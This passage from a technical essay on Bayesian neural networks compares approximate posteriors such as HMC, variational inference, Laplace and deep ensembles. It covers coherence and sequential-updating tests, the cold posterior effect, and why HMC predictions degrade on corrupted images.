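| Mean-field VI | 2.33 | −41.12 | 46% | 1.67 |

Here the scores reveal large failures, such as that of mean-field VI, but are less reliable for finer distinctions. SGHMC had the same coverage as HMC and a slightly better log-likelihood, but its intervals were almost 50% wider and its errors were larger. Black-box alpha, which minimises a different divergence than ordinary variational inference does, had a better log-likelihood than the ensemble but twice the error.

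The last comparison also illustrates the 2024 finding by Deshpande and colleagues that a higher test log-likelihood need not mean a more accurate posterior approximation, or even a lower prediction error. Sheinkman and Wade cite this finding as their reason for leaving test log-likelihood out of their study of network architectures.

Sheinkman and Wade measured error and coverage, which are hard to interpret without a trusted reference. They used NUTS and mean-field VI to fit networks with one hidden layer of 20 to 2,000 units to noisy points from a curve. NUTS predicted more accurately at every width, but its intervals for the curve were too narrow, especially in wide networks. Mean-field VI with ReLU units had better coverage. With ReLU units, adding layers improved mean-field VI but made NUTS worse.

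If the NUTS chains converged, their narrow intervals are the true intervals for that model, and mean-field VI has better coverage despite being a worse approximation. Otherwise, the chains are not a valid reference. Sheinkman and Wade suspect poor mixing, but coverage alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

A well-calibrated method isn't necessarily close to the reference either. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, deep ensembles and mean-field VI had the best-calibrated predictions, although both were further from HMC than the samplers were. HMC was underconfident on the test set, and so were SGLD and the preconditioned sampler, which matched its calibration more closely.

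Held-out scores can even lead to the opposite conclusion about method design. Jordahn and colleagues tested whether modelling the area around each member improves a deep ensemble. They trained each network 30 times on image, text and molecular data, then added SWAG or last-layer Laplace to the members. They ranked five methods by held-out log-likelihood, where 1 is best. For single networks, SWAG had an average rank of 1.4 and the plain network 4.6. For ensembles of 20, the plain ensemble had the best average rank, 2.2, compared with 3.1 for SWAG and 3.4 for last-layer Laplace.

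Shrinking the added Gaussians improved the score in almost every case tested, so by this measure local structure is mostly unnecessary in a large ensemble. Seligmann and colleagues, however, found that local structure consistently brought ensembles closer to HMC. The studies used different networks and ensemble sizes, so they do not directly contradict each other, but a researcher who relied on only one type of measure could draw the wrong conclusion about what the other would show.

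### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

Ober notes that the researchers who popularised deep ensembles in 2017 did not regard them as truly Bayesian. Many papers then presented them as a non-Bayesian competitor that worked better than Bayesian methods. Wilson and Izmailov (2021) object to that description in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*. They argue that every practical method for neural networks is approximate, so methods should be compared by how close their predictions come to the posterior's. If an ensemble comes closer than variational inference, its success supports Bayesian averaging.

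"Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization" explains the success of deep ensembles by treating prediction as numerical integration. A user usually has enough compute to average only 10 to 100 networks. Samples from around one solution tend to give similar predictions, so each extra one adds little. Networks trained from different random starts are more likely to represent different functions that fit the data. The paper compared a deep ensemble and a variational Gaussian with 5,000 HMC samples on a small regression problem. Adding members to the ensemble kept reducing its Wasserstein distance from HMC, while adding samples from the variational Gaussian barely reduced the distance.

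Wilson and Izmailov also answer nine specific objections. One is that ensembles have no prior, and they correctly reply that training with weight decay includes one. Another is that an ensemble does not converge to the posterior as members are added, and they correctly reply that Laplace and variational inference with a Gaussian do not converge to it either.

The second reply does not remove the problem. In the two-weight network, every member of an ensemble ends at one of the two peaks, and both give a slope of 0.9. The ensemble therefore predicts 0.9 with no uncertainty, however many members it has, whereas the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.33. Wilson and Izmailov accept that an ensemble is often a poor choice when the posterior has a single peak. It is also a poor choice in this example, despite the two peaks, because both represent the same function.

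Another objection is that the ensemble weights its members equally. Wilson and Izmailov expect the correct weights to be nearly equal in practice, because training runs reach similar losses and the posterior has a similar shape around each solution. The correct weights are far from equal in the earlier ReLU example, where one side has 81% of the probability. If half the training runs end on each side, the ensemble's mean prediction at x = 1 is 0.45, compared with the exact 0.68.

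For larger networks, Jordahn and colleagues added local structure to their ensembles and estimated the member weights that gave the best predictions on validation data. These weights were almost exactly equal, which supports equal weighting for prediction but not as an estimate of each region's probability.

Some researchers defend ensembles formally by treating them as a variational approximation made of K very narrow Gaussians. Balabanov and colleagues derive this approximation's divergence from the prior, which falls by log K when the Gaussians are well separated. For 50 networks, the reduction is 3.9. Halving the width of Gaussians that are already narrow adds about 0.69 to the divergence for every weight, or roughly 187,000 for ResNet-20. In weight space, the width of each Gaussian therefore affects the divergence far more than the number of Gaussians does. An ordinary ensemble has a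 width of zero, so the case for ensembles rests on their predictions.

An ensemble's predictions depend on its members being different. Yao and colleagues found that an ensemble gave poor uncertainty estimates when its members all reached similar solutions. Seligmann and colleagues found that ensembles of fine-tuned language models were no more accurate than single models. They suspect that the members ended at the same peak of the posterior because they all started from nearly the same pretrained weights.

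Ensembles also did poorly in a task that relies directly on uncertainty. In *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization*, Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023) used networks to choose the next input to try when searching for the maximum of an unknown function. HMC was generally the best method for networks with a distribution over all their weights. Deep ensembles consistently did worse than the other methods on synthetic test functions and often stopped improving well short of the maximum. Linearised Laplace also did poorly on the synthetic problems with a single objective. The ranking varied considerably from problem to problem.

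## Testing an approximation without a reference

For most networks in use, nobody can run HMC long enough to get a reference posterior. But exact Bayesian updating has properties that we can check using only a method's own predictions and updates. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* proposes tests of this kind, and notes that the literature has not discussed how good an approximation must be to count as Bayesian.

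### One batch or several

When observations are independent, exact updating gives the same posterior whether the data are used all at once or in batches, because the likelihood is a product and the order of its factors doesn't matter. If a coin's probability of heads has a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), then the posterior after h heads and t tails is Beta(1 + h, 1 + t), and the predicted probability of heads on the next toss is (1 + h)/(2 + h + t). Three heads and a tail therefore give Beta(4, 2) and a prediction of 2/3. Updating on two of the heads first gives Beta(3, 1), and using that as the prior for the other two tosses gives Beta(4, 2) again.

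An approximation can break this rule, because each update starts from the previous approximation instead of the exact posterior. If we replace the single observation in the two-weight network with five observations of y = 1 at x = 1, each with noise variance 0.5, the exact slope is still 0.84 ± 0.33, because the five together carry the same information. Mean-field VI gives 0.80 ± 0.41 when fitted to all five at once, but 0 ± 0.23 when fitted to one at a time, with each fit serving as the prior for the next.

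A single observation this noisy is too weak to move the means of the mean-field approximation away from zero, so the first fit only narrows the distribution over the weights around zero. This makes it even harder for the next observation to move the means, so every observation of 1 makes the approximation more certain that the slope is near zero.

The Laplace approximation fails this test by a smaller margin. With two observations of noise variance 0.2, its sampled predictions are 0.73 ± 0.44 after sequential updates and 0.68 ± 0.48 after one joint fit. The sequential answer happens to be closer to the exact one, but the test can't show which answer is better because it only compares the two with each other.

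### Forgetting old data

Suppose one batch of tosses has eight heads and two tails, and another has two heads and eight tails. Starting from a Beta(1, 1) prior, exact updating gives Beta(11, 11) and predicts 0.5 in either order. A method that halves its old counts before adding the second batch gives a different prediction in each order. If the batch with more heads comes first, the method goes from Beta(9, 3) to Beta(6.5, 9.5) and predicts 0.41. In the reverse order, it predicts 0.59.

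A worse fit to old data is not enough to show forgetting. The exact prediction is 0.75 after the first batch and then moves to 0.5, which fits that batch less well, although the posterior still counts every toss. Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, give a similar example in which a Gaussian model with a single mean is fitted to 110 observations centred on −1 and then 110 centred on +1. Exact updating leaves the estimate near zero, which suits neither group. They call this forgetting too, but the model causes it. To test an approximation, one should compare its sequential result with its own fit to all the data at once.

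*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) proves that exact, deterministic Bayesian updates do not forget. It concludes that variational and Laplace methods do, because they violate the theorem's assumptions. That conclusion is too strong. Violating the assumptions removes the guarantee but doesn't prove that a particular method forgets, so how much it forgets has to be measured.

Kessler and colleagues tested HMC on five two-class problems with two-dimensional inputs, using a small network with ten hidden units per layer. HMC trained on all five problems together classified every test point correctly. When they presented the problems one after another, they fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the HMC samples from one problem and used it as the prior for the next. This network forgot the earlier problems.

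Their chains passed convergence checks, and draws from the mixture predicted the current problem as well as the HMC samples did. They blame the mixture for removing probability from regions of weight space needed for later problems. HMC produces samples, so the mixture had to supply the density for the next prior, and the experiment tested the sampler and the mixture together. Rerunning HMC on all the data avoids the problem but requires keeping it all.

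### Today's prediction and tomorrow's

Under Beta(4, 2), the coin's predicted probability of heads is 2/3. If the next toss is heads, the prediction rises to 5/7, and if it is tails, it falls to 4/7. Weighted by the model's own forecast of that toss, the average is

(2/3)(5/7) + (1/3)(4/7) = 2/3

Under the martingale property, today's prediction equals the expected value of tomorrow's. Fong (2022) describes this property as a condition of predictive coherency. If the expected value of tomorrow's prediction is lower than today's prediction, today's should already be lower.

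Suppose a faulty program adds the prior's counts again at every update. Heads then leads to Beta(6, 3) and tails to Beta(5, 4), and the average future prediction is 0.630 instead of 0.667. A bookmaker can exploit the gap:

1. He sells the program a ticket that pays $1 if a later toss is heads, for today's price of 66.7 cents.
2. He pays the program 63.0 cents for a promise to hand over whatever the ticket is worth after the next toss.
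3. After that toss, he collects on the promise and uses the money to buy the ticket back.

The program loses 3.7 cents whatever the tosses show. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the program must always be able to cover its debts, its largest certain loss is TV/(1 + TV) of its wealth, where TV is the total variation distance between today's prediction and the average future prediction.

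The martingale property also matters outside betting. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) considers a model that fills in missing outcomes in a clinical trial. If the property fails, the predictions can depend on whether the model fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first, although the order has no bearing on the outcomes. The language models tested in the paper satisfied the property over short sequences of generated data but violated it over longer ones.

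### Results for neural networks

Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, tested these properties on synthetic regression and real image classification. They report strong evidence that variational inference, Laplace, SWAG and SGLD update inconsistently, forget old data under sequential updates and violate predictive coherence. The methods could also behave as if they had been trained on new data when they had not. They do not name HMC among the methods. According to Reason and colleagues, the paper's coherence check compares scores on a test set, so it would miss changes in the predictions that leave the score the same.

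Reason and colleagues compare the predictive distributions themselves. In each round, they draw new outcomes from the model's own forecast, update the model on them and record the change in its predictions. For a classifier, this is the change in the class probabilities. Their incoherence ratio is

Ψ = |average change|² / average of |change − average change|²

A coherent model has an average change of zero, so Ψ = 0. For the faulty coin program, Ψ = 0.5, so a third of the expected squared change is predictable drift.

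They measured Ψ on 1,000 small synthetic problems, each with 24 training points and three classes. The methods updated on batches of five more points, and the researchers went through all 243 possible labellings of each batch. The last column gives the KL divergence from the true class probabilities to the predictions before the update:

| Method | Ψ | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact updating | 0 | 0.171 |
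| Mean-field VI, IVON | 0.006 | 0.366 |
| Laplace, KFAC | 0.007 | 0.310 |
| Mean-field VI, Bayes by backprop | 0.010 | 0.362 |
| Transformer trained to predict from a dataset | 0.010 | 0.168 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.018 | 0.406 |
| Laplace, full covariance | 0.019 | 0.270 |
| Laplace, diagonal | 0.047 | 0.269 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.117 | 0.478 |

The ranking by Ψ is not a ranking by quality, since full-covariance Laplace has almost three times the Ψ of the KFAC version but predicts better. In both variational methods, the divergence from the prior was also weighted by only 0.1, which sharpens the target distribution.

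Sampling noise can also look like incoherence. Reason and colleagues tested BART, a model that sums many regression trees and samples them with a Markov chain, on three regression datasets. Its median Ψ was 0.71. Rerunning the chain with a new random seed and no new data changed the predictions by about as much as the average drift after an update, because the 100 draws from each run were equivalent to about two independent draws or fewer. A short chain on a neural network could fail for the same reason, even if its stationary distribution were exactly right.

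### Importance weights

A different kind of check compares the densities directly. For weights w drawn from an approximation q, the importance ratio is

r(w) = p(D | w) p(w) / q(w)

As *Bernstein Flows for Flexible Posteriors in Variational Bayes* (2022) notes, this ratio would be constant if q were the posterior. If q is too narrow, a few draws in its tails have enormous ratios. The Pareto k-hat statistic measures how heavy the upper tail of the ratios' distribution is. It is the shape parameter, k, of a generalised Pareto distribution fitted to the largest ratios (190 of them for 4,000 draws). The share of ratios above a large value R falls off roughly as R^(−1/k), so a larger k means a heavier tail.

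*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) gives the usual thresholds for k-hat. Below 0.5, the ratios have finite variance. Between 0.5 and 0.7, weighting the draws by their smoothed ratios still gives usable estimates, and above 0.7 the estimates are unreliable. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) applies k-hat to variational inference. When k-hat is small, the same weights can also correct the remaining error in the approximation. When it is large, the user should tune the approximation further or use a sampler instead.

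If the posterior is a standard normal and q has the right mean but variance v below 1, then k = 1 − v. So k reaches the 0.7 threshold when v is 0.3, where q's standard deviation is 55% of the correct value. In the two-weight network, the negative log posterior grows as w²/2 far out along either axis, but the negative log density of both the mean-field VI and full Laplace approximations grows as 5w². Their k is therefore 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9, so both fail the check, although linearised predictions from the Laplace approximation are close to exact.

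High dimension makes the diagnostic much stricter, because the errors in all the weights add up in the log ratio. Suppose every weight is independent and has 90% of its correct variance. The standard deviation of the log ratio is then 0.07 for one weight, 2.2 for a thousand and 37 for the 270,000 weights of ResNet-20. With a thousand weights, importance sampling needs about 500 times as many draws as sampling the posterior directly would. In theory k is still 0.1, but a few thousand draws don't reach the part of the tail where that value applies, so the estimate, k-hat, is much higher. The diagnostic would reject this approximation even if the predictions were nearly right.

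*Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024) used variational inference to estimate the distances of supernovae and found that k-hat did not track the errors in those distances. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* recommends also computing k-hat for r(w) multiplied by the quantity of interest. This makes the check more relevant to the prediction but does not remove the noise in r(w).

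The statistic can also miss serious errors. If q matches one side of the earlier ReLU example perfectly and puts no probability on the other, every draw has the same ratio. The statistic then looks ideal even if that side holds only 19% of the posterior probability.

### What passing shows

A program that ignores every coin toss and always predicts 0.5 passes all three tests of updating, because it gives the same answer for any split or order of the data and its prediction tomorrow equals its prediction today. Simulation-based calibration can also fail to detect a method that ignores the data.

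Methods that do learn from data can also pass the test despite errors. After three heads and a tail, the MAP estimate of the coin's bias is 3/4. Predicting with it ignores all uncertainty about the bias, yet the expected estimate after another toss is (3/4)(4/5) + (1/4)(3/5), which is also 3/4. The test detects the error only if the target is a pair of tosses. The predicted probability of two heads is 0.5625 before another toss, but its expected value afterward is 0.57. The method that halves its old counts also satisfies the martingale property for a single toss, even though it discards evidence from earlier tosses.

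Approximations made of samples can also pass a test without being accurate. Reason and colleagues represented the posterior of a logistic regression by 8,192 HMC draws and updated it by reweighting the draws according to the new data. Their test never rejected this method. But reweighting is exact Bayesian updating for a prior confined to the sampled weight settings, so any other 8,192 settings would also have passed, and the result does not show whether HMC had found the posterior.

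Small violations are hard to detect. In the same study, an approximate Gaussian process had a Ψ clearly above zero on all 30 train-test splits, but the formal test rejected it on only four within 500 updates. The tests can therefore reject an approximation, but passing them does not show that it is accurate.

### Where failure matters

Inconsistent updates may never affect a model that is trained once and then only makes predictions, but Pituk and colleagues warn about them in active, continual and transfer learning. Continual learning uses the posterior from earlier tasks as the prior for the next one, and Bayesian transfer learning does the same with a pretrained model, so errors in the approximation become errors in the prior. When Kessler and colleagues split handwritten digits into five successive tasks, variational inference with a single output layer preserved performance on the earlier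 tasks barely better than ordinary training did.

Active learning chooses which data to label next by predicting how each choice would change the model. One standard formula subtracts the expected entropy (a measure of uncertainty) after the update from the entropy of the current prediction. Another subtracts it from the entropy of the average future prediction. The two formulas give the same result for a coherent model, but in the experiment with 1,000 synthetic problems, they led to different batches in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the approximation.

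Reason and colleagues measured the damage in a linear regression where they could compute everything exactly. A mean-field model chose 100 points, one at a time. The table shows how much higher its average test loss was than if the exact posterior had chosen the points:

| How the points were chosen | Noise variance 0.8 | Noise variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of today's prediction | 0.270 | 1.966 |
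| Entropy of the average future prediction | 0.008 | 0.920 |
| At random | 0.156 | 0.929 |

With the standard entropy formula, the model did worse than random choice at both noise levels. Changing the formula nearly eliminated the loss at the higher noise level, but at the lower one the mean-field variances were so inaccurate that the model did no better than random choice. On the synthetic classification problems, too, how much a disagreement hurt performance was unrelated to Ψ and depended more on the model's accuracy.

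## When the more accurate posterior predicts worse

Even a perfect approximation can predict badly, because any mistake in the prior or the likelihood carries over into the posterior. Bayesian prediction is optimal when the true function is drawn from the prior and the data follow the likelihood. No other method using the same data then gives a higher expected log-likelihood on new observations, averaged over functions drawn from the prior.

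That guarantee holds only on average, so a different distribution can still predict better on a single dataset, as the MAP weights did earlier when the true slope was 0.9. Raising the two-weight posterior to the tenth power (T = 0.1) changes the slope estimate from 0.84 ± 0.33 to 0.89 ± 0.10. This cold posterior predicts new observations better than the exact one if the true slope is 0.9, and worse if it is 0.4. Better predictions from a cold posterior on one dataset don't show that the model is wrong, but the same result on many datasets needs an explanation.

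A wrong noise level would produce such wins. If the model assumes noise variance 0.1 but the true variance is 0.01, raising the likelihood to the tenth power turns 5(1 − s)² into 50(1 − s)², the correct term for variance 0.01. A cold posterior also reduces the prior's variance from 1 to 0.1, but a user can cancel this by starting with a variance of 10.

### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that cooling consistently improved predictions on two standard tasks. They sampled the weights of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a text classifier on IMDB film reviews, using a stochastic-gradient sampler with momentum, cyclical step sizes and preconditioning. At T = 1, the samples predicted worse than a single trained network on both tasks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and likelihood improved greatly once T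 was below 0.1, and the samples still beat the trained network at T = 0.0001. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues called the improvement from cooling the cold posterior effect, and asked why anyone should want more accurate approximations to a posterior that predicts poorly.

Other researchers had cooled their posteriors before, sometimes by accident. In one paper, a coding mistake set T to 1/√n for n training examples. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1.

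They then tested possible causes. To check the sampler, they generated data from the prior and likelihood of small networks, so that T = 1 had to be best on average. HMC and their own sampler both did best at T = 1 and agreed closely. On the real tasks, the best temperature stayed below 1 at every batch size. These results suggest that the sampler was accurate, but the check used networks with only ten units per layer, so it cannot establish that the sampler was accurate on ResNet-20.

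They had more reason to suspect the prior, because with standard normal weights, a randomly drawn ResNet-20 gave high probability to the same few classes for every CIFAR-10 image. But changing the prior variance did not remove the effect.

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* reached a different conclusion. On the film reviews, its authors ran HMC at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, with one chain of 40 samples at each. T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood, although colder posteriors had slightly better calibration. For CIFAR-10, they reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues with and without data augmentation, and with two kinds of normalisation:

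| | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, batch normalisation | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Augmentation, filter response normalisation | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| No augmentation, batch normalisation | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| No augmentation, filter response normalisation | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling helped when the training data were augmented and hurt otherwise, whichever normalisation the network used. This test used the original stochastic-gradient sampler, not HMC, so it shows what triggers the effect only in that sampler. Combining augmentation with cooling still gave the highest accuracy, which is a practical reason to use both.

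### Augmentation and the likelihood

With augmentation, the sampler uses a random version of each image at every step. If there are K possible versions, its gradient is on average the gradient of

(1/K) Σ log p(y | version k, w)

This is the logarithm of a product of K likelihoods, each raised to the power 1/K, so each version counts as 1/K of an observation. If the versions were as informative as K separate photographs, the likelihood would need a temperature of 1/K to give them full weight. Flips and crops of one photograph are less informative than that, so the appropriate temperature would be between 1/K and 1.

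Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, describe this as a softening of the likelihood. They also argue that the usual likelihood for classification is a poor fit for clean labels. A regression model has a noise variance that the user can set, but a standard classifier has no equivalent. Suppose that every set of class probabilities for an image is equally plausible before training. Observing the label once raises the expected probability of the correct class to 2/(C + 1), where C is the number of classes. That is 18% for ten classes and 2% for a hundred. With the likelihood at temperature T, it becomes

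(1 + 1/T) / (C + 1/T)

which is 55% for ten classes at T = 0.1. Since nearly all CIFAR labels are correct, the cooled likelihood is closer to what a user believes about them.

These percentages do not describe a real network, because its prior over weights does not make all class probabilities equally plausible. According to *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, wide Gaussian priors may already favour very confident classifiers, which would explain why HMC did well without cooling.

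The strongest evidence for Kapoor and colleagues' account is that changing the likelihood removed the need for cooling. They used a likelihood based on a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over sets of class probabilities), which has an explicit setting for label noise. With this likelihood, T = 1 matched or beat cold posteriors, even with augmentation. Nabarro and colleagues had earlier averaged the network's outputs over the augmented versions of each image, which gives a valid likelihood, but cold posteriors still predicted better. A valid likelihood was therefore not enough, which fits the argument that the likelihood also has to describe the label noise correctly.

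### Curated labels

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, gives another reason for a sharper likelihood. The people who build image datasets often discard ambiguous pictures. Suppose that S people label each picture independently and it enters the dataset only if they all agree. The probability that all of them choose class y is

p(y | x, w)^S

which is the likelihood at temperature 1/S. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8, three labellers all choose "cat" with probability 0.512 and all choose "dog" with probability 0.008. In the remaining 48% of cases they disagree and the picture is thrown out.

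The discarded pictures also help to settle a technical dispute. Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that a cold posterior is just the ordinary posterior of a model with a different likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues rejected this argument because class probabilities raised to a power no longer sum to one, and the shortfall depends on the weights, so it does not cancel. In Aitchison's model, the shortfall is the probability that the labellers disagree. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, a 2024 thesis, shows more generally that a cold posterior is an ordinary posterior if the prior may change along with the likelihood.

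Aitchison tested the theory on Galaxy Zoo 2, a set of galaxy images with about 50 volunteer labels each. One dataset contained 12,500 galaxies chosen at random, and a curated one contained the 12,500 on which volunteers agreed most, with the same balance of classes. Cooling changed the test error and log-likelihood by a factor of about three on the curated data, but by only about 20% on the random sample. Training on both used random rotations as augmentation, so augmentation alone cannot explain the difference.

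Another of his experiments is less decisive. He trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using either one label or about 50 labels per image. Cooling helped a lot with one label and far less with 50. But 50 labels make the likelihood about 50 times stronger, so the result fits any theory in which the likelihood is too weak. In a third experiment, he added random errors to the labels. Cooling stopped helping and eventually hurt, as expected if its benefit depends on clean labels.

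Curation cannot be the whole explanation for CIFAR-10, because the labels are equally curated with and without augmentation. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021), Noci, Roth and colleagues reproduced the effect with each of curation, augmentation and the prior as the only cause. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* adds that, in all three cases, a wrong model produces the effect only if its posterior underfits. Cooling shifts probability towards weights that fit the training data better, so it cannot help a posterior that already fits too closely.

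### Cooling as a correction for a poor approximation

The approximation can also cause the effect. At T = 1, mean-field VI gives the two-weight network a slope of 0.80 ± 0.41, which is too uncertain. When it is fitted to the posterior at temperature T, it gives each weight a variance of T/10 and the slope a mean of 0.9 − T/10. At T = 0.62, the slope is 0.84 ± 0.33, the same as under the exact posterior at T = 1. Cooling corrects the predictions even though nothing was wrong with the model. It also makes the approximation worse in weight space, because each weight's standard deviation falls from 0.32 to 0.25, further below the exact value of 0.51.

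*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of error and shows that cooling can compensate for it. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compares seven approximations on three image datasets, with four families of prior (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t), temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷ and no data augmentation. Mean-field VI benefited clearly from cooling, and linearised Laplace gave mixed results. Temperature had little effect on ensembles whose members repel each other in weight space, and somewhat more on those with repulsion in function space. The choice of prior made almost no difference.

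That last result conflicts with earlier work by Fortuin and colleagues, who found that heavy-tailed priors reduced the effect in some networks. They had used a stochastic-gradient sampler, but their supplementary tests with mean-field VI also showed little sensitivity to the prior. Differences between priors that appear with a sampler may not appear with a more restrictive approximation. Cheng and colleagues also kept each prior's scale fixed, so they did not test whether a better scale would help.

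*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) still described the effect as not fully explained. Sommer and Rügamer now attribute much of it to augmentation and the choice of likelihood, not to a flawed posterior. Cheng and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because they had no reference posterior and could not separate errors in the model from errors in the approximation. As of late 2026, the evidence points to several causes whose importance depends on the dataset and the method. It does not support the original suspicion that the exact posterior of a standard network generally predicts worse than ordinary training, at least on test data that resemble the training data.

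### Corrupted images

On corrupted images, HMC did much worse. The authors of *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to the CIFAR-10 test images at five intensities. The networks had trained only on clean images:

| Method | Accuracy on corrupted images | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 70.9% | 0.133 (between chains) |
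| One trained network | 71.0% | 0.334 |
| SGHMC, cyclical and preconditioned | 73.4% | 0.205 |
| Mean-field VI | 75.4% | 0.245 |
| SGHMC, cyclical step size | 76.4% | 0.194 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 77.0% | 0.220 |
| SGHMC | 78.2% | 0.203 |
| SGLD | 78.8% | 0.214 |

Every method that used less compute than the HMC reference matched or beat it. The sampler closest to HMC was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than SGLD, so choosing a method for its fidelity to HMC would have reduced accuracy here.

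In some cases HMC did much worse than the averages suggest. At the strongest level of pixelation, HMC was 44% accurate and a single trained network 69%, according to *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, a follow-up study by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021). They also tested smaller networks, including a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. On photographs of house numbers, it was nearly 20 percentage points less accurate with HMC than with ordinary training. Rotating or shifting the digits did little harm, but adding noise did a lot.

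### One dead input

Izmailov and colleagues explain the failure by looking at inputs that never vary during training. In pictures of handwritten digits, for example, the pixels in the corners are always black, with value zero. Take a network with one ReLU unit and two inputs:

f(x) = w2·max(0, a1·x1 + a2·x2)

If x2 is zero in every training example, a2 never affects the output and the likelihood doesn't depend on it. With independent priors, the posterior is

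p(w2, a1, a2 | D) = p(w2, a1 | D) · p(a2)

The posterior of a2 therefore equals its prior, however much data there is. Training with weight decay instead pushes a2 to zero, where its prior density is highest.

Now suppose x2 is no longer zero at test time. To isolate its effect, hold w2 and a1 at 0.949, so that the network predicts 0.90 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The table compares the MAP prediction with the average over a2, drawn from its standard normal prior:

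| x2 | MAP prediction | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 4.25 |

At x2 = 3, drawing a2 = 1 gives a prediction of 3.75, and drawing a2 = −1 switches the unit off and gives zero. The ReLU keeps the two errors from cancelling. Without it, the average would stay at 0.90 while the spread grew. Many dead inputs make the problem worse. With 100 of them, each equal to 1 at test time, the sum of their random contributions has a standard deviation of 10, so the average prediction is again 4.25.

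The argument also applies to combinations of inputs that stay constant, which matters for CIFAR-10 because its photographs have few pixels that are always black. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal in training, the data determine only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior spread. Noise that makes the pixels unequal then lets this random difference affect the prediction. In a convolutional layer, the same holds for patterns within the small patches it processes. Shifting an image produces mostly the same patches, which explains why shifts do little harm.

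To test this, Izmailov and colleagues split the digit images into directions of high and low variance. Along the low-variance directions, the HMC weights had almost exactly their prior distribution, while the trained weights were close to zero. Noise in the 50 lowest-variance directions hurt HMC much more than the trained network, while noise in the 50 highest-variance directions affected both about equally.

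### Why worse approximations can be more robust

A deep ensemble avoids the problem because each member has weights near zero in the unused directions. Mean-field VI avoids it only in part. It gives the weight on a dead input its full prior variance, just as the exact posterior does. But when two inputs are always equal, it underestimates the variance of the difference between their weights, which happens to help. For example, in a linear model with standard normal priors on its two weights, noise variance 0.1 and one observation at (1, 1), the difference has an exact posterior variance of 2, but mean-field VI gives 0.18.

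In one comparison on noisy digits, HMC was 43.2% accurate, mean-field VI 62.5% and a single trained network 70.6%. On brightened digits, their accuracies were 22.3%, 68.9% and 50.6%. Mean-field VI beat the trained network on the brightened digits, so closeness to the MAP weights cannot explain all the differences.

The mechanism also doesn't explain why SGLD did best on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, because a converged SGLD chain would draw unused weights from their prior too. Izmailov and colleagues discuss ensembles, dropout, SWAG and variational inference, but not SGLD.

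Cooling narrows the spread of the unused weights, but it is a crude fix. On the digits, cooling to T = 0.01 improved predictions under some kinds of noise, worsened them on brightened and striped images, and made little difference on average.

### A prior that follows the inputs

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior called EmpCov, which gives the first layer's weights the covariance

αΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. Weights for directions in which the inputs vary get a wide prior, and those for constant directions get a variance of only ε. With ε = 0.01 for the dead input, the average prediction at x2 = 3 returns to 0.90. EmpCov uses the training inputs but not their labels. For convolutional layers, Σ is the covariance of the image patches.

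The new prior greatly improved HMC's accuracy under noise and made it competitive with deep ensembles on images from other datasets. However, HMC still did worse than ordinary training on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, and the prior alone helped little for a convolutional network on digits. Units in later layers that always output zero during training cause the same problem, which a prior on the first layer cannot fix.

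EmpCov also adds an assumption that may be false. The standard posterior is uncertain about the effect of x2 because the data contain no information about it. If x2 came from a sensor that was switched off during training, its effect could be large, and a wide prediction would be appropriate. With corrupted photographs, people know that a bright corner pixel doesn't change the digit, but the standard prior doesn't include this knowledge.

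### Could incomplete sampling explain the result?

Bushnaq's objection suggests that the HMC chains may have predicted badly because they had not covered the posterior. However, the dead-input result follows from Bayes' rule and would hold even for a perfect sampler. HMC is also especially reliable in the dead-input directions, because its trajectory length was set for weights whose posterior is as wide as their prior. The EmpCov experiments also count against this explanation, since changing the prior while still using HMC recovered much of the lost accuracy.

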